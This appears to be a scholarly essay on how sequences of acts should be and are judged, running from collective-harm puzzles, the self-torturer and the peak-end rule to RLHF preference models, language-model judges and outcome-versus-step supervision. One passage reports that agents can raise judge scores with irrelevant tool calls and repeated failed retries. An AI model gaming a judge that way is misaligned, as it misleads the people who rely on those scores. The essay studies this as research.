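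Nefsky objects that there may be no trigger. In one of Kagan's examples, villagers share a lake, and the fish will die out if everyone takes one more than the quota. Kagan assumes that some particular fish is one too many. Nefsky replies that there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that cannot. If so, no villager has a small chance of taking the decisive fish, and we can't calculate the expected harm by multiplying that chance by the size of the disaster. One could raise a similar objection about the torture machine. The victim's answers have to change at some point, but if he is unsure whether what he feels counts as pain, he might describe the same feeling differently on two occasions.

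A defender of Kagan has two good answers. The first is that the harm may come in degrees, so each extra fish caught weakens the population a little and no boundary is needed. The second uses a common theory of vagueness, on which a statement is true if it holds wherever we reasonably draw the line. Wherever we draw the line between a healthy population and a failing one, the loss of one fish takes the population across it. "Some fish makes the difference" is then true, although we cannot say which fish, and a villager can calculate the expected harm as before. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* raises a possibility that neither answer covers, that whether one more act contributes anything is indeterminate in the world itself and not just in our language.

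Nefsky's own solution, in her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help to cause an outcome without making a difference to it. A villager who takes an extra fish can then help to destroy the fish population even if it would have died out without him. But a reviewer who did not know what the other villagers were doing could hardly recognize that his extra fish was helping to cause a collapse.

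### The self-torturer

The same problem can arise for one person who cares only about his own life. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who wears a device that sends electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try out all the settings, and then he must either stay where he is or move up by one for $10,000. He can never move back down. The argument for moving up goes as follows:

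1. He cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next.
2. If two settings feel the same to him, the higher one is better, because it comes with another $10,000.
3. It is reasonable to choose what he prefers each week.
4. So it is reasonable to move up every week, until he reaches 1,000.

At setting 1,000, the self-torturer has $10 million and is in excruciating pain. He would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences run in a circle. No numerical values can represent them, because each setting would need a higher number than the one before, and 0 would need a higher number than 1,000. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's comparison with eating, where one more bite won't make us look fatter but very many will.

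Kagan's argument about the torture machine counts against the claim that no two neighbouring settings feel different. He notes that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had a similar idea in a 1997 paper on self-torture. If the man's reports must change somewhere between 0 and 1,000, some increases in the current do make him feel worse, perhaps only in how often he reports discomfort. The puzzle may then be another case of rounding. Suppose each payment is worth 1 to him, and the pain at setting n costs him 0.003 × n²:

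| Setting | Money | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | −30 | 70 |
| 167 | 167 | −83.7 | 83.3 |
| 333 | 333 | −332.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −3,000 | −2,000 |

He should stop at 167. The next increase would add 1.005 to his pain, slightly more than the payment is worth. If he counts each increase as painless, he will never see a reason to stop. Even if he can't feel any single increase, he can avoid this mistake by using the weekly trials to compare settings that are far apart. If he compares 300 with 150, he will find that the extra money is not worth the extra pain.

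The second premise is also doubtful if two settings can feel the same when he compares them directly but feel different when he compares each with setting 0. One setting could then hurt more than the other even though he can't tell them apart directly. But someone who thinks that pain is only as bad as it seems in a direct comparison can keep the premise and accept that the man's preferences are circular.

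Quinn accepts that the man's preferences form a circle, but rejects the idea that the man should do what he prefers each week. He thinks the man should pick an acceptable stopping point and keep to it. Chrisoula Andreou explains in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* why the standard theory of rational choice does not support this. Suppose the man has planned to stop at 100. When he gets there, he would still prefer to stop at 101, and he still can, so under the theory he should not stop at 100. The same reasoning rules out every setting below 1,000. Quinn thinks the man's preference for each step really conflicts with his rejection of the whole series, and that the rejection should take priority. It remains unclear why a decision he made at 0 should count for so much at 100, when he has learned nothing new since.

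### Projects with no definite point of failure

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman look for the answer in the man's longer-term aims. A "vague project" is one with no definite moment of completion. Their main example is writing a book, where both how good the book has to be and how long it may take are vague. Taking one morning off will not stop anyone from writing a book, but taking every morning off will. They think a writer may be rational in taking any particular morning off, but irrational if she takes so many that the book never gets written.

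The self-torturer similarly aims to live without serious pain. If someone offered him a single choice between two neighbouring settings, he should take the higher one and the money. In the series, however, he has to stop at some reasonable setting, although he doesn't have to stop at any particular one. So being permitted to take one step does not mean he may keep taking steps without limit.

If they are right, even a reviewer who knows all the earlier steps cannot judge the sequence by asking whether each step was acceptable. She could approve every morning off, or every post by the assistant who posts one customer's name a day, and still have to condemn the sequence.

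In another blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell doubts that people have such projects. He finds it strange for a writer to aim for some vague level of "good enough". It seems more natural to want a better book, and sooner. Each morning off is then a loss, because it sets the book back. Suppose that loss is 2, and the writer's first free morning of the month is worth 5 to her, the second 3, and the third 1. She should take the first two mornings off but not the third. A reviewer who knows how many she has already taken can then judge each request separately.

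In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects that the puzzle about vague projects may be just the ancient paradox of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, but adding enough grains does. Everyone has to deal with this paradox, so it gives us no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's problem does not depend on the paradox. Elson replies that their argument fails for the self-torturer and does not extend to most vague projects.

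White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both their explanation and the appeal to earlier plans incomplete. The case for vague projects seems weakest where small losses are real and measurable, as with pain that can be measured by how often people report it. It is stronger where an aim either succeeds or fails and no measurement would reveal the dividing line. Even then, the writer could treat each morning off as adding a small chance of failure, which raises the dispute between Kagan and Nefsky again.

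### Satan's apple

If a bad plan has finitely many steps, someone who judges plans by their steps can always insist that one of the steps must have been bad. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case where this reply is not available. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take any finite number of them without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. Staying matters most to her, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

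Satan tells Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking this piece gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway, and taking this piece still gives her more apple. So whatever she does about the rest, she is better off taking this piece. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

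Suppose staying is worth 100 and the whole apple 1, and the pieces are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. After n pieces Eve has 100 + 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which goes up with every piece. The gains from the separate pieces add up to 1, but if she takes them all, her total falls from 100 to 1, a loss of 99. Adding up the changes that each step makes to the value so far works for any finite plan, but it gives the wrong answer here because there is no last step at which the loss could occur. If the penalty applied from the millionth piece on, Satan's argument would fail, since someone who had taken 999,999 pieces should refuse the next one.

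When there are finitely many options, Satan's kind of reasoning is sound. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of choosing an outfit. If your green trousers improve every outfit, the best outfit includes them, because you could improve any outfit that doesn't. But this assumes that there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best option, because she can always improve on a finite number of pieces by taking one more. If she has to choose all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think she should not follow Satan's argument and can take some large finite number. With the sizes above, twenty pieces would give her all but about a millionth of the apple.

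Eve's problem is harder if she decides about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can irrevocably commit herself to stopping after twenty, she should. Merely intending to stop won't help, because after the twentieth piece she will have as much reason to take the next one as before. If she is certain that none of her choices influences later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking his piece.

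They therefore deny that Eve has been irrational. Her problem, they say, is that she cannot bind herself. They also reject separate standards of rationality for sequences, because people only ever make particular decisions at particular times, and a verdict on the whole sequence would not motivate anyone to choose differently. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold the opposite view. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) disputes the defence based on binding. He argues that we should not excuse a decision rule just because the only people it leads to disaster are those who cannot bind themselves, and that doing so would have surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory.

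The outcome also affects a common argument that circular preferences like the self-torturer's are irrational. The argument is that a trader could offer someone with such preferences a series of exchanges, each of which she would accept, that together leave her worse off. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that a trader could exploit Eve in the same way, although her preferences have no obvious flaw. The paper considers several ways out, including binding, and concludes that if they all fail, this kind of argument is invalid.

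## How people judge sequences of acts and events

Psychologists have studied how people judge sequences, whereas the arguments so far concern how people should judge them. The experimenters controlled the acts or events in a series and asked people to judge the series as a whole.

### A longer pain that people prefer

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial used the other hand and added 30 seconds to the same 60, during which the water slowly warmed to 15 °C. This was still painful, but clearly less so for most people. When people later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the long one, 69% according to the web page *The Duration Neglect Paradox*.

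The long trial contains all of the short one plus 30 more seconds of pain, so nobody who added up the pain would choose it. The choice also violates temporal monotonicity, Fredrickson and Kahneman's (1993) term for the weaker principle that adding painful moments to an experience should make it worse and adding pleasant ones should make it better. A discounted sum, which gives later moments less weight, also satisfies this principle, so it can't explain the choice either.

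The usual explanation is the peak-end rule. As *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) describes it, we can predict how people remember an episode fairly accurately from a weighted average of its most intense moment and its final part. Suppose someone rates her pain out of 10 every ten seconds, and we give the peak and the end equal weight:

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 |
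| Sum | 48 | 66 |
| Average | 8 | 7.3 |
| Peak and end | 8 | 6.5 |

Someone who averaged the ratings would also prefer the long trial, so this choice alone does not show which rule people follow. The rules differ in how the middle ratings count. If the four middle ratings of the short trial fell to 2, the average would drop to 4, but the peak-end score would still be 8. *Decision-making with distorted memory* cites evidence for the peak-end rule from medical procedures, judgments of short but happy lives, and satisfaction with material goods.

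Judgments that follow the peak-end rule are compositional, because the ratings of the moments and their order determine the overall verdict, but they are not additive. However, the people in the cold-water experiment were remembering pain they had felt, whereas a reviewer of a plan usually has the steps in front of her. *PREFAB* (2026), which presents a method for collecting people's ratings of their own emotions, also notes that most studies of the rule use single, discrete experiences rather than long episodes of overlapping events.

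In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) considers a doctor who can prolong a painful procedure unnecessarily so that it ends more gently. If she does, her patient will suffer more but judge the episode less bad. She should stop early if she goes by the amount of pain, but continue if she goes by the patient's later judgment. Anyone who designs a plan to get the best possible rating afterwards faces the same choice.

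### Misconduct that grows gradually

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported four experiments on whether people overlook cheating that gets worse little by little. In the first, 76 people looked at photographs of jars of pennies and approved or rejected somebody else's estimate of the amount in each jar. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jars always held about $10, but the estimates changed over 16 rounds:

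- For 38 people, the estimates were about $10 for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 for the last six.
- For the other 38, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they reached about $14 in round 11, and then stayed there.

Participants had a small incentive to approve inflated estimates. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but the computer checked one in ten, and they lost $5 if it found they had approved one outside the 10% limit. Approving an estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents and cost 50 cents in expected penalties.

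Both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds. Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to accept inflated estimates after a gradual rise, partly because they didn't notice it. Someone who compared each estimate with the previous one would never see a rise of more than about 4%, although the final estimates were 40% too high. The self-torturer makes a similar mistake if he compares only neighbouring settings.

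Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study and that it did not confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. The paper is therefore no longer good evidence that people overlook gradual misconduct.

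Even if the result had held up, it would not have shown that people tolerate misconduct more when it grows slowly. Participants did not learn the true amounts during the experiment, so someone who had just accepted an estimate of $13.60 might have come to believe the jars held about that much.

*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites work by Welsh and colleagues suggesting that gradual changes make it easier for people to stop applying their moral standards to their own conduct. That could be true even if people are good at spotting gradual changes in others.

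Observers seem to think about where a series of acts is heading once they recognize one of the acts as wrong. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, in *On the Highway to Hell*, found that people expect someone who has committed an immoral act to behave worse in the future than in the past. Immoral acts that were only attempted did not have this effect. But if each small increase in cheating looks acceptable, nothing prompts the observer to expect worse.

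### Balancing good and bad deeds

In *Principles of moral accounting*, Johnson and Ahn (2021) studied how people judge someone who does both harm and good. Online participants read ten short stories, such as one about someone who drops two pounds of litter and then picks up about two pounds. They rated the person from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised). The four studies below each had 82 to 137 participants, after excluding those who failed a memory check. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants.

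| Comparison | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Harm alone, or harm followed by an equal amount of good | The good deed reduced blame, but the person still got some | 1.07 |
| An equal amount of good, or twice as much | Doubling the good reduced blame only slightly | 0.25 |
| Harm then good, or good then harm | People blamed the person more when the harm came last | 0.60 |
| Good that repairs the same harm, or similar good elsewhere | Direct repair reduced blame slightly more | 0.19 |

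The results in the first two rows are compatible with people adding the values of the two acts. If dropping litter counts as −3 and picking up the same amount counts as +2, the total is −1, which is still blame. Picking up twice as much may count as only +2.3, if the value of a good act does not grow in proportion to its size.

The effect of order is harder to reconcile with adding, but the stories differed in more than order. In one, Riley uses five pounds of plastic and later donates $9 to an ocean clean-up to offset it. In the reversed version, Riley donates first, then uses the plastic "since" the donation has already offset it. Readers may have blamed Riley for using the donation as an excuse. This fits Johnson and Ahn's explanation that people infer guilt from a good deed that follows a harm, and a sense of entitlement from a harm that follows a good deed. In their data, judgments of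 character statistically explained at least part of the effect of order on blame. Judging character this way may be reasonable, but the resulting blame is a poor measure of how much harm a plan does, since the amount of litter is the same in either order.

Earlier research on order had mixed results. Johnson and Ahn cite studies in which first impressions dominated, and others in which people gave much more weight to what someone did near the end of their life.

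The comparison in the last row resembles the substitution test because it replaces one good deed with another of about the same value. A separate group rated how much good the deeds did, and gave almost equal scores to similar good done elsewhere and to unrelated good deeds (5.28 and 5.30 out of 10). Swapping these did not significantly change how much people blamed the person. Blame did change when similar good elsewhere replaced direct repair, but for that pair Johnson and Ahn relied on making the stories similar and did not check the ratings. People may have thought that direct repair did more good, so the result is only weak evidence that the value of a good deed depends on which harm it accompanies.

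None of these comparisons distinguishes adding from averaging. To tell them apart, we can compare an excellent deed alone with the same deed plus a mildly good one. If the deeds are worth 4 and 1, the second raises the sum from 4 to 5 but lowers the average from 4 to 2.5, so someone who averages will think less of a person for the extra good deed. According to Zhang and colleagues, who review earlier research on people, averaging describes well how people judge character from several traits. It describes judgments of wrongs less well. When someone has committed two wrongs, the overall judgment leans towards the worse one, and when good and bad deeds are mixed, the worst deed dominates.

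Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, found that a person's ethical history affects how people judge that person's good deeds but not their bad ones. A rule that combines judgments of isolated acts could therefore be better at predicting how bad deeds contribute to the overall judgment than how good deeds do.

### What people compare when they train reward models

Developers often train reward models by showing people two short segments of an AI system's trajectories and asking which is better. To learn from the answers, they need to assume something about how people choose. The standard assumption is that each step has a reward and people tend to prefer the segment with the larger sum:

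probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum for A − sum for B)).

If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's sum is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that modelling people's judgment of a sequence as the sum of their judgments of its steps assumes a lot. People would have to judge every step independently, give each the same weight, and add up the results accurately. The paper attributes the popularity of this approach to its simplicity and mathematical convenience, not to psychological evidence. The peak-end rule, for example, suggests that people who watch a segment play out will give more weight to its later and more intense moments.

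Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how far each segment falls short of the best available choices. They call this shortfall regret. Let V be the total reward that the best choices would earn from a given position onward. If chance plays no role, then

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)).

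Suppose a van loses 1 point with every move until it reaches its destination, which is five moves away, so V(start) = −5. We compare two segments of two moves each:

- The van drives towards the destination. The sum is −2 and the van is now three moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.
- The van drives away from the destination. The sum is again −2, but the van is now seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

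Someone who compares sums will be indifferent. If we replace the sum in the formula above with negative regret, the probability of preferring the van that drives towards its destination is about 98%.

The accounts can also favour opposite segments. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher sum because it has not lost any points yet, but the car that escapes has the lower regret.

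A plan's regret is also a sum, the total of its steps' shortfalls. But a step's shortfall depends on what the agent could have done instead and what it can still do afterward, so we can't judge the step in isolation. In the office leak, suppose the assistant goes through the three steps in a fixed order and may skip any of them. The best possible total is 2. It is still 2 after the assistant exports the list and makes the folder public, since the assistant can stop there, so those steps have no regret. Saving the reports takes the total to −47, so that step has a regret of 49. This matches Chappell's rule that the wrong step is the one that leaves no acceptable way to continue.

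In tasks where chance plays no role, the two accounts make the same predictions about two segments that start in the same place and continue to the end of the task. Their predictions can differ for unfinished segments.

Knox and colleagues tested the accounts on people with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Moving the van cost 1 or 2 points depending on the road, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50. After learning the rules, people compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. The researchers analysed 1,812 preferences from 50 people, leaving out those who understood the game poorly or preferred hitting a sheep. They measured how well each account predicted the answers with a loss, where lower is better:

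| Account of people's choices | Loss | Typical probability it gives to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability. Regret predicts individual answers better, but neither account predicts them well. Pairs with the same difference between their sums give stronger evidence against the standard assumption. Among these, people still tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's position, with correlations of around 0.3, so they were paying attention to something besides the rewards within the segment.

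The regret account also assumes that people can recognize the best choices. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route usually was not. With more complicated plans, people may find it even harder to tell how far a step falls short of the best one.

When a task involves luck, it is also unclear whether people judge decisions or results. Buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Someone who compares sums will favour the winning ticket, while someone who compares regret will count the purchase against the buyer. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question.

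Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested such influences in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed 39 people the sum for each segment, 43 people its regret, and 42 people neither. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved towards whichever one they saw. In another experiment, with ten people in each group, teaching people to calculate the sum or the regret had a similar effect. Changing only the wording of the question shifted choices in some settings but not in others.

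When people moved to a new game, those trained to add up rewards continued to do so, but those trained to compare regret showed no significant change compared with an untrained group. The researchers suspect that learning to compare regret and learning a new game was too tiring. These results make it unlikely that people have one fixed rule for judging sequences, and suggest that adding is easier to teach than comparing regret.

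Developers who assume the wrong rule for how people compare sequences will misinterpret what their reward model has learned. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people compare regret but developers assume people compare sums of rewards. The learned score for a step then reflects how good the choice was compared with the best alternative, but the developers treat it as the step's reward.

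People can also express a judgment by interrupting a system to correct it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) proposes two ways to interpret the interruption. The person may have seen the behaviour get steadily worse until the accumulated errors were too large, or may have thought it improved to a peak and then declined. These interpretations give different training data because the early steps were getting worse under the first and better under the second.

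### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge trajectories. Nobody appears to have repeated the cold-water or penny-jar comparison with language models as judges, so it is unknown whether the models follow the peak-end rule or overlook gradual misconduct. Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which models gave extra weight to extreme acts, comes closest to the work on moral accounting, but it did not test how the order of a person's acts affects the verdict.

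*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among these judges' known biases a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning steps and consider only whether the final result is correct. This resembles the weight people give to endings. But the purpose of a solution is to reach the final answer, so a judge may focus on that answer for reasons unrelated to memory or the order of the steps.

Other errors look as if judges added up the steps, giving each some credit regardless of what it achieved. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges tended to rate more tool use as more helpful, so an agent could improve its score with irrelevant actions. They also rewarded an agent for retrying after an error even when it repeated exactly the same failed action. The judges also became less accurate as trajectories got longer, especially when comparing two complete trajectories at once.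 An apparent peak-end effect in a long trajectory could therefore simply mean that the judge had lost track of the middle.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a language model that compared pairs of trajectories preferred the one it saw first about 60% of the time. To separate this effect from any effect of the order of steps within a trajectory, researchers need to randomize which trajectory the model sees first or have it rate one trajectory at a time.

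*Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the peak-end rule in reinforcement learning agents that use neural networks to estimate the value of situations. These agents become biased towards extreme moments when the learning method passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps without adjusting for how much the learning signals vary. The paper argues that the human peak-end rule has the same kind of origin, but the similarity does not show that people's judgments come from the same mechanism. The result also concerns agents learning from rewards, not language models reading a record.

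*trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a method that would suit a direct test of the peak-end rule. It pairs trajectories built so that researchers already know which contain a fault, and can count a warning about a clean one as a false alarm. Researchers could take a trajectory that ends with a serious fault and make a second version that adds a minor fault after it. A judge that adds up faults should rate the longer version as worse, while a judge that follows the peak-end rule should rate it as better.

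## Feedback on each step and feedback on the outcome

Developers who train an AI system on multi-step tasks can give it feedback on every step or only on the result. Suppose a trajectory has H steps, a number that researchers call the horizon. Write s₁, …, s_H for the situations the system was in, and a₁, …, a_H for what it did in each. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the two kinds of feedback by what a training record contains:

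- Process supervision: (s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_H, a_H, r_H), with a reward r for each step.
- Outcome supervision: (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H, R), with a single number R for the whole trajectory.

The learner sees every step under both process and outcome supervision, but under outcome supervision it gets no judgments of individual steps. It has to infer how good each step is from the outcomes of whole trajectories, whereas a reviewer of plans judges the whole from its steps. If the learner succeeds, developers can train a process reward model without paying anyone to judge steps.

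### Early experiments on mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths problems and found that they led to similar final performance. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) with harder problems, a stronger model and much more human feedback.

A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and people marked each step as positive, negative, or neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that was still valid. The researchers used labels only up to the first mistake. The step labels therefore gave the same information as a verdict on the whole solution, plus the location of the first mistake if there was one. The process reward model was trained on 800,000 step labels from 75,000 solutions. The outcome reward model was trained to predict whether a solution's final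 answer was correct.

To test a reward model, the researchers used it to select the best of many solutions to a problem and checked that solution's answer. The process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model scored 63.8%. Taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

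However, the two models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, and the step labels were concentrated on wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, each with one of three kinds of feedback: the large model's label for each step, its label for the whole solution, or an automatic check of the final answer.

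Verdicts on steps worked best for every amount of data. But the large model's verdicts on whole solutions also worked noticeably better than checking final answers, because an answer check rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Part of the advantage of step feedback over answer checking may therefore come from a more reliable verdict on the solution, rather than from locating the mistake.

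These experiments measured how well reward models choose among finished solutions. The researchers did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. Mathematics also suits step labels unusually well, because someone who has read the earlier lines can often tell whether the next one follows. In the office leak, by contrast, someone who judged each of the three steps in isolation would label them all positive.

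Since then, researchers have found two ways to avoid paying for human step labels. Some estimate step scores automatically from outcomes, and others train directly on outcomes, as DeepSeek did with R1 in 2025. Jia and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why outcomes might be enough.

### Working backward from totals

The method finds a reward function whose values add up, along each recorded trajectory, to as close as possible to the recorded total. The learner then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and can apply any training method that requires them.

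Suppose totals lie between 0 and 1 and there are n trajectories. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions / δ) / n).

C measures how well the data cover the policy's steps. If C stays the same, a plan twice as long needs about eight times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. That is a large increase, but far better than a requirement that doubles with every additional step.

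The result is surprising because errors in the step rewards can cancel. If the learned function scores one step 0.2 too high and another 0.2 too low, the total is still correct. But suppose two routes lead into the same situation and two lead out, and the data include all four combinations. For the errors to cancel every time, both routes in must have the same error, say +0.2, and both routes out must have −0.2. A new trajectory through this situation then gets the right total too. So the learner can value policies correctly even if it scores single steps incorrectly.

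The theorem assumes that the total really is a sum of step rewards. To see what happens otherwise, suppose a learner sees each of the eight combinations of the three office steps equally often, together with its value to the company. It then looks for one fixed score per step. The best fit is −5.25 for each:

| Steps carried out | True value | Sum of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
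| Any one | 1 | −5.25 |
| Any two | 2 | −10.5 |
| All three | −47 | −15.75 |

The learner would rate doing nothing as best, and more data would not correct this, because no fixed scores for the steps add up to the true values. Jia and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming the true reward function is among the candidates. In the office example, a designer could satisfy this assumption by letting a step's reward depend on the current state of the files and the folder.

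### What the data have to cover

To calculate C, we divide how often the new policy takes each step in each situation by how often the policy that produced the data did so. C is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps with two options each, the data come from random choices, and the new policy always takes the first option. The data contain each of the policy's steps half the time, so C = 2, but they contain its whole sequence only once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories, so the same ratio for whole trajectories is over a million. Earlier analyses often relied on the ratio for whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for single steps is enough, so a learner can evaluate a sequence that nobody has tried, as long as the data include each of its steps in the situation where it would occur.

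This helps only if different trajectories pass through the same situations. When a language model writes text and each word or word fragment counts as a step, the situation usually includes all the text so far, so the last situation identifies almost the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues note that the two ratios then become essentially the same.

If we include the full history in the description of a situation, we can therefore always write a plan's value as a sum of step rewards, but we will have hardly any data on each step. If we include less history, we will have more data on each step, but the rewards may no longer add up to the plan's value.

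### Rewarding a step for improving the prospects

Another way to get step rewards from outcomes is to let a policy μ finish the task many times from the same point and average the results. This can give two different scores:

- The Q-function is the average total from now on if the system takes the step and then follows μ.
- The advantage function is the Q-function minus the average total from now on if the system follows μ from the start. It measures how much the step improves on μ's average prospects.

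Developers have used both advantage functions and Q-functions as step rewards for language models. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage function of any policy, however bad, as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, while using a Q-function can change it. Their counterexample for Q-functions has two steps, such as choosing a software library and then using it. A powerful library is worth 1 if the system uses it well and 0 if it uses it badly. A simple library is worth 2/3 if used well and 1/2 if used badly. The policy μ chooses the powerful library and would use either library badly.

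Choosing the powerful library has a Q-value of 0, because μ would go on to waste it, and choosing the simple one has a Q-value of 1/2. If the system then uses the library well, the scores add up as follows:

| Plan | True value | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the powerful library well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Use the simple library well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

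A system that maximizes the sum of Q-values chooses the simple library and loses 1/3. The Q-values count the simple library's prospects twice, once when the system chooses it and again when it uses it. Advantages avoid this double counting because each one subtracts the prospects the system had before that step.

We can explain this with a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell on "reward shaping" (adding extra rewards to help a system learn). If we give every situation a number Φ, with Φ = 0 at the end of the task, and add Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, the added terms cancel over the whole task except for −Φ(start). That remainder is the same for every policy, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best. If Φ is the average total reward that μ would earn from a situation onward, each step's new reward is, on average, the advantage. The Q-function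 adds Φ(next situation) without subtracting Φ(current situation), so the terms don't cancel.

However, a reviewer cannot determine which steps to approve from even a sound set of step rewards. In the example, choosing the simple library has the higher advantage, 1/2 against 0, although the best plan starts with the powerful one. The first step is scored as if μ's bad habits were fixed, much as an actualist treats Professor Procrastinate's habits as fixed in advising him to decline the review. Only the sum over the whole plan gives the right ranking. If μ learned to use both libraries well, choosing the powerful one would get the higher score.

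Knox and colleagues explain people's preferences using regret, which is closely related to advantage. When chance plays no role, a step's regret is the negative of its advantage relative to the best policy.

### The cost of having only one label

Jia and colleagues left open how much more data outcome supervision requires. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answer this for learners that learn only from a fixed set of records.

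In their setting, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the total over H steps is between 0 and H. The label for a trajectory may be noisy, as long as it stays in that range and equals the true total on average. For example, a 20-step trajectory with a total reward of 10 could be labeled 0 half the time and 20 the other half.

Their algorithm estimates the step rewards and the value of the current policy together. Among estimates that fit the data well, it favours those that rate the current policy lower relative to the one that produced the data. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values and repeats. The pessimism keeps it from choosing actions whose estimated values are high only because the data contain little about them.

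Under some technical conditions, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most H²√(C/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm thus needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on H and ε. The hard case in their proof has only two options per step, good coverage and no randomness between steps, so the difficulty comes entirely from the labels.

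With a label for every step, the corresponding minimum from earlier research is of the order of H³/ε² trajectories. Having only one label raises that minimum by a factor of H, or raises the error by a factor of √H if the number of trajectories is fixed. For H = 20, the leading term is 8,000 with a label for every step and 160,000 with only one. The corresponding term in the analysis by Jia and colleagues is H⁵, or 3.2 million.

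The hard case is hard because the labels are noisy. When a label can be wrong by many points, it takes a great many trajectories to detect that one step is worth a tenth of a point more than another. If the labels were exact totals, two trajectories that differed only in that step would be enough.

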